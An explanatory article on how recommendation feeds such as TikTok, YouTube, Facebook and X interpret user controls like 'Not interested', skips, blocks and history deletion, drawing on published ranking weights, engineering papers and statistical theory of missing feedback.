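# User feedback as a means of steering recommendation feeds, and how it misleads the model

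## The controls people have and how a feed learns from behaviour

A recommendation feed is a stream of videos, posts or articles that software, called a recommender, chooses and orders for each user. The recommender uses statistical models trained on users' past behaviour, such as what they watched to the end, liked, shared or scrolled past. YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X all have recommenders, and all give users buttons and settings for changing what they see. Many people also change their ordinary behaviour in the hope of influencing what the recommender shows them.

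*You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives an everyday example of why someone would bother to use feed controls. A woman whose friend is being tested for a serious illness spends two weeks reading everything about it and watching explainer videos. The results are reassuring and she loses interest, but the feed may keep showing her content about the illness because her record still looks like that of someone who wants to know more.

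She can object in many ways. She can hide a video, press "Not interested" on it, or dislike it. She can mute or block the account that posts such videos. She can delete the two weeks from her watch history, search for something else, or pick other topics from a list. On some apps she can reset the whole feed. She can also leave the controls alone and deliberately swipe past every illness video as fast as she can.

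Any of these might work as a control, changing the feed the way she meant for as long as she meant. Any of them might also leave the recommender with a false picture of her. Both can happen at once. If she skips videos she likes to get some variety, she may get it, but the recommender may also record that she dislikes those videos. The main question about user feedback is therefore when a signal is a usable control and when it teaches the model something untrue. Answering it requires knowing roughly what the system does between her action and the next screen.

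### From a pool of videos to a feed

The first step is retrieval. A large platform has too many eligible videos to examine each one for each user, so the recommender fetches a smaller pool of candidates, usually hundreds or thousands. It can find them through the accounts and topics a person follows, or through the behaviour of other people. For example, TikTok explains in an outline of its own system that if two users have engaged with the same two videos and one of them engages with a third, the system may predict that the other will too. The woman in Trattner's example watched the same videos as worried people, so her pool now probably contains other videos they watched.

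Ranking comes next. For every candidate, models estimate how likely this user is to do each of a list of things. TikTok's list includes liking, sharing, commenting, finishing the video, skipping it, and marking it "Not interested". Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, has a longer list, with taking a screenshot, joining a group and clicking the "X" that hides a post. The recommender then combines the estimates into one score per item and sorts by it. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum,

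$$S=\sum_a w_a\,p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the estimated probability that the user takes action $a$ on this item, and $w_a$ is a weight that the company chooses, positive for a share and negative for a hide.

In a ranking system of this kind, "Not interested" is one more action to predict. When the woman presses it, the model should raise its estimate that she would press it again on a similar video, which lowers the score of such videos. But the score also includes the estimate that she will watch to the end, which two weeks of worried viewing have raised. Which effect is larger depends on the weights and on how much one press changes the estimate.

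Meta names five signals that Facebook uses to predict whether someone will click "X" on a post, and all five count how many posts the person has viewed over the past day, week or fortnight. None concerns what the post is about. Meta presents these as a selection, so the prediction may well use a post's subject too, but the list suggests that a good part of it depends on how heavily someone is scrolling.

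After ranking, TikTok checks whether neighbouring videos are too alike (two that use the same sound, for instance) and swaps some of them out. It also applies fixed rules at various points, such as one that keeps videos from account holders under 16 out of the feed. Such a rule is a filter, meaning that it removes an item whatever score the model gave it. Some user controls are also filters, such as blocking an account or listing forbidden words. A filter removes exactly the items that match its rule. Meta's *User Control* gives the example of a vegetarian who hides suggested posts with "meat" or "steak" in the caption or hashtags. A photograph of a steak captioned "Sunday lunch" would presumably get through.

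A user's reactions go back into the system by two routes. The fast route is her own record. TikTok's inputs to its next predictions include the videos someone has recently watched, finished, liked or skipped, so her reactions can change her feed within hours. The slow route is retraining, in which engineers use everyone's logged reactions as training examples, each with a label that gives the right answer. Meta (2022) described the general practice of treating an interaction as a positive label and the absence of one as a negative label. Under that scheme, a video that a user finished in a state of dread becomes a positive example for the model that estimates finishing, and the label doesn't record the dread.

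### Why the examples are mostly behaviour

People act far more often than they state a preference, so the training data is lopsided even if nobody decided that statements matter less than actions. When Facebook introduced its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, Meta reported that presses on them were a few orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary interactions. Someone might use the buttons once a month and like or comment on posts every day. Some people never press them, so the system has no history of presses to use for them.

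Part of the reason is that pressing a button takes effort and interrupts what the person was doing, whereas watch time is recorded automatically. The design of the apps adds to that effort. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, a study of TikTok's main feed, point out that "Not interested" sits behind a long press or inside the Share menu, where many users may never find it. They also quote TikTok's own advice that the best way to curate the feed is "to simply use and enjoy the app". On a service built around following people, someone who has tired of a subject can unfollow whoever posts about it, but a feed that works mainly from watch time offers no equally obvious option.

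Because people rarely press "Show more" or "Show less", Meta's engineers first trained a model on plentiful actions such as likes and shares, then adjusted it on the presses. If they had labelled every post without a press as a negative example, the model would have predicted almost no presses for most people and so would hardly have affected ranking. Instead, they trained it to estimate which of the two buttons a person would choose if made to choose. The model can make this estimate even for people who have never pressed either button, using the presses of others with a similar history, so one user's "Show less" can affect what another user sees.

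There is a decent case for using behaviour as evidence, because everyone supplies it without extra effort and it stays current from day to day. People who volunteer opinions are also an unrepresentative sample. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which only a small share of users gave direct feedback, and those users tended to be more expressive. Trattner objects that behaviour does not reveal the reason behind it. A person can finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her or because she is checking whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably separate these. That seems right, though it applies to button presses as well. Meta noticed that some people liked a post and then asked for less of it, and guessed that they had seen enough of that kind of thing.

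### Explicit, implicit, and implicit on purpose

Researchers have long sorted feedback into two kinds. Explicit feedback is an action whose stated purpose is to tell the system a preference, such as pressing "Not interested". Implicit feedback is ordinary behaviour from which the system infers a preference, such as watching a cookery video to the end.

After interviewing users of Chinese social media apps, Li and colleagues split implicit feedback in two. They added a category called intentional implicit feedback, which is behaviour that looks ordinary but that a person performs to influence later recommendations. Their example is Ariela, a design student who uses Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Her feed has become repetitive, so she quickly skips videos of a kind she normally enjoys, hoping the app will show her something else.

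A fast skip can have several meanings. In their experiments on TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues had their automated accounts skip a video by watching it for between 0.2 and 2 seconds, which is roughly what a person does. Suppose a log shows that somebody left a cat video after one second. She may have been bored and moved on without thinking about the recommender. She may have meant the skip as a no, as deliberate as pressing "Not interested". Or she may be Ariela, who likes cats but has seen too many of them this week. By the definitions above, the skip is never explicit feedback, since the app offers it as a way of getting to the next video, but in the second case the viewer treats it as if it were. All three cases leave the same entry in the log. A model that treats the entry as dislike is about right in the first two cases and wrong about Ariela's tastes in the third, even if it changes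 her feed in the way she wanted.

### What a signal covers, and for how long

Pressing a feedback button is a vague signal even when it is sincere. Meta's engineers gave the example of someone who clicks "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible. The person may want fewer posts by the cousin or fewer posts about cars, and the button doesn't let them specify which.

"Not interested" could refer to at least four things. The woman who has had enough of illness videos may be rejecting this video, perhaps because she has already seen it. She may be rejecting the creator, whose tone she finds alarming, or the topic, whoever covers it. Or she may be rejecting the format, and would still read an article about the illness. Li and colleagues class "Not interested" as feedback on a single object, the post itself. Any effect beyond that post is the model's extrapolation, which can go too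 far or not far enough.

Some controls have labels that specify what the user wants less of. On YouTube, "Don't recommend channel" applies to a creator, and "Show fewer Shorts" applies to a format (Shorts are the site's brief vertical videos). After a user selects "Not interested", YouTube also lets them give a reason, such as "I've already watched the video" or "I don't like the video". These reasons call for quite different responses from a recommender, but without the follow-up, the feedback would be identical.

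The scope of a request also includes how long it lasts. Trattner distinguishes three requests that tend to share a single button: show this topic less often, pause it for a month, and leave it out until further notice. Most controls have no stated duration, but a few last for a fixed period. Meta lets people snooze suggested posts for 30 days. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can ask for more or less of something in a public post addressed to "Dear Algo", and the request lasts three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

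A company can treat a press of a control as an instruction, which holds until the user withdraws it, or as evidence to weigh against other data. A block is an instruction, while a "Not interested" that feeds a prediction is evidence that later viewing can outweigh. Trattner wants an explicit pause or removal to hold for its stated time, so that reading one related article does not cancel it, but would let softer "show less" requests go on adapting. The newest controls have not settled which approach to take. Since October 2026 Facebook users have been able to describe what they want in their own words, and *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) quotes Meta's promise that recommendations will adapt within the same session. According to Trattner, Meta also explains that it combines these requests with the signals it already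 has, so they are evidence even when they are worded as instructions.

### The controls as of late 2026

The table below lists the main controls on five platforms. The information comes from the companies' own pages, including YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*. For X, it also comes from a guide by Axios (2026). Availability varies by country and device.

| Platform | Against an item or account | By topic, word or format | Starting afresh, or going round the recommender |
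|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | "Not interested"; dislike; "Don't recommend channel" | Topic buttons; "Show fewer Shorts" | Delete or switch off watch and search history |
| TikTok | "Not interested" | Manage Topics; keyword filters | Refresh the For You feed |
| Instagram | "Not interested"; mute; block | "Your Algorithm" topics; Hidden Words | Reset suggested content; Following feed in date order |
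| Facebook | "X" to hide a post; "Not interested"; snooze; block | "Your Algorithm" requests in the user's own words | Friends tab |
| X | "Not interested in this post"; mute; block; unfollow | Interests list in the settings | Lists of chosen accounts |

All five offer a button with nearly the same wording, but the companies promise rather different things when people press it. TikTok says it will limit how much of "that content" it recommends. YouTube says only that the feedback "may be used to tune your recommendations", though it lets people delete all their past presses. Facebook's version temporarily changes the ranking score of a post and others like it. Meta has renamed this pair of buttons from "Show more" and "Show less" to "Interested" and "Not interested", but its June 2026 description still uses the old names. Axios expected the button on X to have a gradual effect and noted that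 users report mixed results.

The topic controls are also weaker than they look. Manage Topics lets people turn a subject up or down, but TikTok (2025) said when announcing it that the settings "won't eliminate any topics entirely". People who want to remove a subject have to use the keyword filters, which match words rather than subjects.

A reset is too broad a fix for a complaint about one topic. Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024) explains that it clears the recommended content in Explore, Reels and Feed, after which personalisation starts again from whatever the person interacts with. The woman with the healthy friend would lose the recommendations she liked along with the illness videos. If a new illness video appeared and she watched it out of habit or lingering worry, the recommender would start learning to show her more of them again.

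## Published code and engineering papers on what a press does to the model

Pressing "Not interested" can change a feed in four ways. The recommender can filter out items, lower the scores of certain items by rule, add the press to the record from which it predicts the user's next actions, or store the press as an example for training the next version of the model. One press may trigger several of these. On Threads, "Hide" filters out the post itself and also helps to limit similar posts, according to Meta's *Instagram Threads Feed AI system*. Meta doesn't specify which of the other methods it uses to limit similar posts. This matters because the methods differ in speed, reach and duration.

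### Four routes from a press to the feed

According to the documentation of its published code, X (2026) builds the "For You" feed at each request by gathering candidate posts, filtering out those that come from accounts the user has blocked or muted or that contain words she has muted, and then scoring the rest. A block therefore takes effect at the next fresh request and lasts until she lifts it, but it doesn't affect other accounts that post the same things.

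An item whose score is lowered by a rule can still be recommended if it scores well enough on everything else. One example is Facebook's temporary change to the scores of a hidden post and others like it. Another is a "feedback fatigue" rule in Twitter's 2023 code, which a personal blog, *X Algorithm System Diagram*, describes as suppressing content similar to what a user had rejected. Such a rule can act as fast as a filter. Engineers decide what counts as similar and when the reduction ends.

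X's ranking model takes a user's engagement history as input and predicts how likely she is to like, share or reject each candidate. If a press is added to that history, it can change the next predictions without any retraining. How far the change spreads depends on associations the model has already learned from other people. The effect weakens as newer actions fill the history.

Training is the slowest way for a press to take effect, but it reaches the most users because the same model serves everybody. A user can't look up how long a training example will affect the model, though each later batch of data dilutes its effect.

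Even the fast routes can seem not to work if the user checks too soon. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which examines the code X released in August 2026, found that X stores up to 750 scored posts for 180 seconds. If at least 500 are available when the user refreshes, the system can reuse them without fetching or scoring again. Someone who presses "Not interested" and refreshes immediately may therefore see posts scored before the press.

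### What Twitter's 2023 weights do to a post

In March 2023 Twitter, now X, published much of its recommendation code and, separately, the weights in its ranking score. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major social media platform had published such a formula before. It is the weighted sum of predicted actions from the previous section, with numbers filled in. Four of its terms are enough to show how a press works:

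$$S = 0.5\,p_{\text{like}} + 13.5\,p_{\text{reply}} - 74\,p_{\text{negative}} - 369\,p_{\text{report}} + \dots$$

*Engagement Weight Calculator* gives the weights for likes and replies, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the two negative weights. According to Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm*, the negative term covered asking to see a post or its author less often, blocking the author and muting the author. A mild request therefore counted the same as a block in the formula.

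Suppose the woman who has had enough of illness posts is about to be shown another one. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are Twitter's. The model estimates the chance that she will react negatively at 1 in 1,000 before she presses anything and 4 in 1,000 afterwards.

| Predicted action | Weight | Chance before | Contribution | Chance after | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
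| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 10% | 0.050 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 2% | 0.270 | 2% | 0.270 |
| Negative feedback | −74 | 0.1% | −0.074 | 0.4% | −0.296 |
| Report | −369 | 0.01% | −0.037 | 0.01% | −0.037 |
| Score | | | 0.209 | | −0.013 |

Suppose a post about gardening scores 0.048 for her. The illness post scores well above it before the press and below it afterwards, even though the model's estimate of the chance that she will object is still only 4 in 1,000. If the press had raised that estimate only to 2 in 1,000, the illness post would have scored 0.135 and stayed ahead. The two posts score the same when the estimate is about 3.2 in 1,000.

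Narayanan welcomed the large negative weight because it meant people could improve their feeds by spending some time teaching the system what they didn't want. That is right about the formula, but the weights don't show how far one press moves the prediction.

### X's release of 2026

X's May 2026 documentation listed "not interested", mute, block and report as four separate predictions, each with a negative weight, but didn't give the values. The weights were released on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on that release, gives −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author, −31.2 for blocking the author and −234 for a report. It also gives positive weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link.

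People divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and began repeating that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X's developers added a comment to the code to correct this. The weights multiply the predicted chance that this particular viewer will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. The developers also explained that the negative weights are so large because the predicted chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. So, on average, the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds (468 divided by 1,000).

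If the weights partly compensate for how rare an action is, their order is harder to interpret than it looks. The penalty for a block is much smaller than the others, which Social Media Today took to mean that X had reduced the effect of blocks on other users. It might only mean that the model predicts more blocks than mutes. A filter removes a blocked account's posts from the blocker's feed before scoring, so her predicted chance of blocking matters for the accounts she hasn't blocked yet.

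X's list of filters includes none for "Not interested". It does include one for posts a person has already seen, which would have removed the rejected post anyway. Any other effect of pressing "Not interested" has to come through the model's predictions.

X has repeatedly changed the weight it gives a predicted "not interested" press. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by the user Mick from early December 2026, compares successive releases and shows the weight moving from −43.2 in August through −47.52, −52.272 and −53.07 to −55.72. The penalty grew relative to the weight for copying a link, which stayed at 20, but shrank relative to the weight for a like, which rose from 0.5 to 0.708. It was 86 times the weight of a predicted like in August and 79 times in December.

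Narayanan noticed that the 2023 formula did not appear to use predictions of how long someone would pause on a post, and approved, because people can't help staring at things they would never choose to share. In the August 2026 code, however, each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, according to JOPR. If the model predicts that the worried woman will spend a minute on an illness post, that adds 0.24, enough to offset a rise of about half a percentage point in her predicted chance of pressing "not interested". JOPR warns against treating such sums as an exchange rate between behaviours, because the typical size of each prediction also matters.

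When the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, X compresses the post's total into a narrow band just above zero, below every post with a positive total. In practice this comes close to removing the post, though it can leave the band as soon as the predictions change.

### One person's press in another person's feed

The formula applies the penalties only to the individual viewer, as Social Media Today reported, but the model that supplies the predictions learned from everyone's reactions, just as Facebook's model learns from everyone's use of "Show less". According to Antipov, X's developers say in their comments that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly.

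Instagram does something similar with skipping. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, it predicts whether someone will scroll past a post using the number of times other people scrolled on after viewing it. So when Ariela, the design student, skips a post she likes on a feed like this, she slightly raises the predicted chance that other people will skip it.

This sharing is useful most of the time, but it also gives organised groups a reason to press on purpose, as campaigns of coordinated blocking on Twitter tried to do. X partly guards against this by counting a negative reaction towards ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed, so a crowd that arrives through a link shared in a chat should have little effect on ranking. JOPR adds that mass reports could still influence moderation or other systems outside the ranking formula.

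### Training a model not to recommend

The ranking model can only demote videos that the retrieval model has already fetched. If the retrieval model keeps filling the pool with illness videos, the ranking model has to demote them every time, and on some days the pool may contain little else to rank above them. *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (Wang, Halpern and colleagues, 2023), by a team at Google, addresses the problem at the retrieval stage.

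A sequential recommender takes a user's past actions in order, $s$, and assigns each video $y$ a probability $p(y\mid s)$ of being the next one the user will respond to well. Engineers usually train it only on videos that users responded to well, adjusting the model to reduce $-\log p(y\mid s)$ for each one, which means raising the probability it gives that video. The history $s$ may include dislikes, but nothing in this training rewards the model for acting on them. People who dislike a car video tend to be shown car videos and watch a fair number of them, so a model trained this way can even treat the dislike as a sign of interest in cars.

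The Google team added a second sum, which they called a "not-to-recommend" loss:

$$L=-\sum_{\text{liked}} r\,\log p(y\mid s)\;-\;\sum_{\text{rejected}} w\,\log\bigl(1-p(y\mid s)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ and $w$ set how much each example counts. The second sum penalizes the model for giving a rejected video a high probability in the situation where the user rejected it. If the model gave that video a 50% chance, the penalty is 0.69 (before multiplying by $w$). At 2% it is 0.02. Training therefore pushes the probability down strongly when it is high and very little when it is already low. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss, so that training minimized $\log p$, would work badly because $\log p$ has no lower limit. The model could keep lowering its loss forever by making one unlikely video even less likely.

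Such models normally compute $p$ by comparing a list of numbers representing the user's history with another representing the video. To lower the probability of one video, training has to shift these lists, which also lowers the probability of videos with similar lists. Users want "Not interested" to generalise in this way, but the effect can spread too far. Since the rejected examples include histories with earlier rejections, the model can also learn what usually follows a dislike. A new dislike can then take effect immediately through the record of past actions, without waiting for the slower process of training.

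The team used a counterfactual simulation to test whether the model had become more responsive. They fed it versions of a user's history that differed only in the action taken on an item, then compared the recommendations, so any difference must come from the action. Comparing people who disliked a video with people who didn't would not have isolated this effect, because the two groups differ in taste and similar recommendations might have dropped after a dislike anyway. The new loss made the model respond more strongly to negative feedback in the simulation, and the team also reported success in live experiments on a large commercial recommender. The simulation covers only the model's immediate response, leaving out the ranking stage and whatever the user does next.

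The team counted implicit negative feedback as well as explicit dislikes, so this kind of loss could also train a model on misleading skips like Ariela's.

### Few presses, and noisy ones

All of this depends on having presses to learn from. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, counted them in a public dataset from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. The data follow 27,000 people for a month in 2022 and record every press on "Do not recommend" or "Report". Of the people who pressed either one at least once, 60% did so on at most 1 video in 1,000, and over 95% on at most 1 in 100. The median person in this group watched 4,623 videos in the month, so for them 1 in 1,000 means fewer than five presses.

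Even these figures overstate how common negative feedback is, because they cover only the 29% or so of the sample who gave any. Across the whole sample, about one person in ninety gave negative feedback on more than 1% of what they saw.

The engineers also could not make up the shortage from watch time alone, because people watched rejected videos in much the same way as the rest, skipping many at once and watching a good number to the end. In some cases, people left a video after half a second on average, saw it again later, watched it for nearly 11 seconds and then rejected it. De Toni and colleagues suspect that they were checking the video before rejecting it. A system that relied on watch time would score the second showing higher than the first. About 8% of the group were also shown a video that they had already rejected, which a simple filter would have prevented.

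*Recommendations with Negative Feedback via Pairwise Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes work with the Chinese retailer JD.com in which negative feedback far outnumbered positive feedback and could overwhelm it, presumably because every product a shopper passed over counted as negative. Whether negative feedback is scarce or overwhelming therefore depends largely on whether ignored items count as rejected.

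Presses are scarce, and they are also a noisy measure of taste. In *CONREC*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied "not interested" presses on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Using product categories as a rough proxy, they identified each user's main negative interest and checked whether the next item the user rejected belonged to it. It did only 7% of the time, and it belonged to one of the user's top four negative interests 17% of the time.

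Chen and colleagues attribute the low figure to Taobao's own filtering, so it doesn't mean that 93% of presses are mistakes. When a user has rejected bulky shoes several times, the system stops showing them, and her next press falls on whatever else is on the screen, such as a phone case. A model that has to predict the next rejection then learns more about what the system showed her than about what she dislikes. The later data therefore look worse as the filter improves. This is one form of a general problem with missing feedback, since people can reject only what the recommender shows them.

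Their remedy was to count every rejection over the following seven days. The main interest then accounted for 18% and the top four for 48%. Some of that rise may occur simply because a longer list of items has more chances to include a match, but the seven-day count does give the model a target that depends less on chance.

Chen and colleagues also found that clicks and purchases crowded out rejections, because their records were at least five times as long. Adding the click and purchase records to an existing language-model recommender cut its success at predicting rejected items by 45%. They therefore trained their own language model, CoNRec, in stages, starting with only the last three days of rejections, then using all rejections, and adding purchases and clicks only at the end. The finished model lists items that a user would probably reject, and the shop can screen out anything too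 similar to an item on the list.

This is also a filter, but its boundaries are learned from the user's behaviour. The older kind, which blocks a whole category after a few presses, tends to remove too much. In one of their examples, a shopper dislikes bulky footwear and wired headphones but would presumably still like to see other shoes. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, describe the same error with films. Someone rejects several horror films because of the jump scares, and the system stops offering all horror, including the psychological horror they love. Zhang, Yang and colleagues want recommenders to use the comments in which people give their reasons, and complain that existing industrial systems often ignore negative feedback. That goes too far as a general claim about buttons, since X and Facebook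 both predict whether a user will press them, but it is more plausible for written comments.

De Toni and colleagues took a different approach and tried to guarantee a result. Their method leaves the ranking model alone and adds a cut-off, so that the feed drops any video with a score below $\lambda$. To choose $\lambda$, they go through past data from $n$ users and find the lowest cut-off that satisfies

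$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the average share of recommended videos that users flagged and $\alpha$ is the largest share anyone is prepared to accept. The extra $1/(n+1)$ is a margin for the limited amount of data. Because a strict cut-off would leave gaps in the feed, the method fills them with videos that the user has already watched without objecting. The guarantee holds on average, provided future users resemble the past ones, so an unlucky individual can still get far more than $\alpha$. It also covers only what people flag. Where most never press the button, a feed can meet the target and still contain plenty that they dislike.

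### Searches, watch history and what deletion undoes

Searches and viewing enter the model mostly as part of the record of past actions. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes how an early version of YouTube's system used them. The model turned each watched video into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averaged the embeddings to summarize the person's viewing. It split each search into single words and pairs of words, gave each piece an embedding and averaged those too. It then used both averages as inputs, along with details such as the user's location.

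The engineers deliberately discarded the order of the searches by averaging them. Someone who has just searched for "taylor swift" will most likely watch one of the results next. A model given the order of searches will therefore fill the home page with those results, and such home pages performed very poorly. That system treated a search as a lasting hint about taste and gave the latest one no extra weight in choosing the next screen. The design is ten years old, and newer models such as X's take in the sequence of a user's actions, so a recent search or view may well count for more today.

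Once an entry is deleted from the record, the model should make its next predictions without it. If the summary is an average of fifty videos, deleting one shifts it by about a fiftieth, but deleting two weeks of illness videos may shift it a great deal. Deletion should therefore work quickly for a person who wants the feed to stop drawing on a particular episode, provided the company removes the entry from every copy that its models use.

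It can't change a model that engineers have already trained on those entries. What the model learned from them stays in its parameters, the numbers that training sets. To remove it exactly, the company would have to retrain the model from a point before it had seen the data. There are approximate shortcuts, called machine unlearning, but X's documentation doesn't mention them. For the parameters that all users share, this hardly matters to one user, because two weeks of one person's viewing is a tiny fraction of the billions of training examples.

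Anything the model has learned about an individual viewer may matter. JOPR found in the code that X represents a viewer by combining her recent actions with an embedding learned for her. It concluded that changing what she engages with should change the candidates, but that her recent actions are not the only thing that defines her. Clearing those actions would leave the embedding in place until further training altered it. X also looks up embeddings through hash functions, which save space by letting different users or posts share entries in a table. If user embeddings work this way, wiping one person's entry would also affect other people's.

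Deletion also removes evidence without adding any. When the woman clears her two weeks of illness videos, she removes a reason for showing them but gives the system no sign that she dislikes them. If the rest of her history resembles that of people who watch medical explainers, some will come back. Deleting past "Not interested" presses on YouTube likewise removes her objections but leaves her viewing history.

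### Missing parts of the published code

Outsiders know far more about X's algorithm than they did in 2023. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* found that the first release lacked key parameters, the list of inputs and the data. Narayanan explained that Twitter left the ranking weights out of the code because it adjusted them too often, and it had already changed them once by the time he wrote. The 2026 release includes the weights, and Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that people outside the company could run some of the systems, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

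However, they can't run the model that ranks anyone's actual feed. X supplied small versions and synthetic data for experiments. *What's missing*, an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists among the omissions the live model's trained parameters and the procedure that builds a user's action history. The missing procedure is the more frustrating omission here, because without it nobody outside X can confirm that the history includes a press on "not interested". X's documentation gives likes, replies and shares as examples of what the history contains. A smaller omission affected Mick, who could only guess whether a new feature was on because X had not published a final switch in the ranking. Several Slashdot readers doubted that the site runs the published code at all, and they have no way to check.

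Even a complete and honest release would leave out the effects a user would notice. Narayanan made this point about paying subscribers, whose posts had their scores multiplied by two to four in 2023. Their reach did not necessarily grow by the same factor. The effect depended on the user, the post and how people responded, and only Twitter could know it, if it had run the experiment. Similarly, a weight of −55.72 determines how much a score changes when the predicted chance of rejection rises by one percentage point, but X has not published how many points a single press adds, for how many kinds of post, or for how long. To find out, people without access to the live model have to press the button on real accounts and count what the feed shows next.

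## Theory of what a press reveals about a preference

Even a company that knew exactly how far one press moves its model would still have to work out what the user wanted. A press depends not only on her preference but also on her mood, what else was on the screen, how deep in a menu the button sits, and whether she thought pressing it was worth the effort. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) similarly advises against treating a star rating as one well-defined measure of how much someone likes a thing, because the rating shifts with the wording of the question, the rater's mood, the available reference points, and the delay between watching and rating. A "Not interested" button collects even less information than a rating, since it records only whether the user pressed it.

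### What one press is worth

An invented example shows how much a press can and can't tell a recommender. Suppose that 20% of the items in a woman's feed are unwanted. She presses "Not interested" on 2% of the unwanted items and, through slips or passing irritation, on 0.05% of the items she wanted. Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a press given a preference into the chance of a preference given a press, then gives

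$$P(\text{unwanted}\mid\text{press})=\frac{0.20\times 0.02}{0.20\times 0.02+0.80\times 0.0005}\approx 0.91$$

Of 10,000 items, she doesn't want 2,000, and she presses on 40 of those. She also presses on 4 of the 8,000 she does want, so 40 of her 44 presses are on unwanted items. Of the 9,956 items she doesn't press on, 1,960 are unwanted. A press therefore raises the chance that an item is unwanted from 20% to about 91%, while not pressing lowers it only to 19.7%.

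The 91% depends heavily on how rare the stray presses are. If she pressed on 0.5% of wanted items instead of 0.05%, there would be 40 stray presses, as many as the sincere ones, and only half of her presses would be on unwanted items. Stray presses add up even at this low rate because wanted items are four times as common as unwanted ones in this feed.

Even if there is a 91% chance that she is rejecting the video, the press doesn't identify her reason. Suppose that when she rejects an illness video, the chance that she objects to that particular video is 40%, to its creator 20%, to the topic 30% and to the format 10%. If she is equally likely to press in each case, the press doesn't change those proportions. The chance that she is rejecting the topic is then 30% of 91%, or about 27%. The recommender needs evidence that separates these explanations, such as a second press on another creator's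 illness video, or a few words from her. A phone review that mentions a "great screen but poor battery", an example from Zhang and colleagues, identifies what the reviewer liked and disliked, which several presses might not do.

### When silence depends on the answer

The example assumed that the press rates were known. A company has only the log, and very different feeds can produce the same log. If 40% of the items were unwanted, and the woman pressed on 1% of those and on 4 of the 6,000 others, the company would again see 44 presses in 10,000 items. It therefore cannot tell from the count alone whether 20% or 40% of her feed is unwanted.

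Statisticians call such data missing not at random, meaning that the chance of an answer being missing depends on what the answer would have been. In the milder case, missing at random, that chance can depend only on the observed data. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that when data are missing not at random, the observed answers generally can't determine the true distribution, however many there are.

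The classic evidence that this happens to recommenders comes from a 2006 survey of listeners to LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports that, of the 5,400 people in the main analysis, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, 78% songs they hated, and only 37% songs they felt neutral about. About 65% agreed that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

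The researchers then asked each listener to rate ten songs picked at random. High ratings were many times rarer for these than for the songs people had chosen to rate. In about 1,700 cases, the same person had rated the same song in both settings, and the ratings agreed well, so the gap wasn't just a result of listeners becoming stricter for the survey. Part of it came from the radio, since listeners could steer their stations towards music they liked. Feeds have both problems, because the recommender selects what people see and people then choose what to respond to.

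Missing feedback also biases a shared model towards the preferences of people who press often. Suppose 100 people each see 1,000 videos they don't want. Ten of them press on one in ten of these videos, and the other ninety press on one in a thousand. The ten produce 1,000 presses and the ninety produce 90, so a tenth of the people supply 92% of the evidence. If the ten mostly object to political videos and the ninety to adverts dressed up as advice, the model will learn much more about the objection to political videos than about the objection to the adverts.

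The standard remedy is to count each response more heavily the less likely it was to appear. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, applied this to recommenders with the inverse-propensity estimate

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{U\,I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}}\frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}$$

Here $U$ and $I$ are the numbers of users and items, $\delta_{u,i}$ is the model's error on user $u$'s opinion of item $i$, and $P_{u,i}$ is the propensity, the probability that the system observes that opinion. For the 100 people, the weighting counts each press from a heavy presser 10 times and each press from a light presser 1,000 times. The weighted totals are 10,000 for the heavy pressers and 90,000 for the light pressers, equal to the numbers of unwanted videos the two groups saw.

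Schnabel and colleagues tested the formula on film ratings they had filled in artificially, so they knew every rating. They revealed 5% of the ratings, with low ones the least likely to appear, and scored two models. The first wrongly predicted five stars for a batch of one-star films, and the second did the same for a batch of four-star films. The first model's true average error was 0.102 and the second's was 0.026. A plain average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse model look far better, because most of the one-star ratings were hidden. The weighted average gave the correct values of 0.102 and 0.026.

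Engineers apply the same idea to in-app satisfaction surveys. *USM* (2024) describes a system that predicts whether each viewer will submit the survey and weights the answers accordingly.

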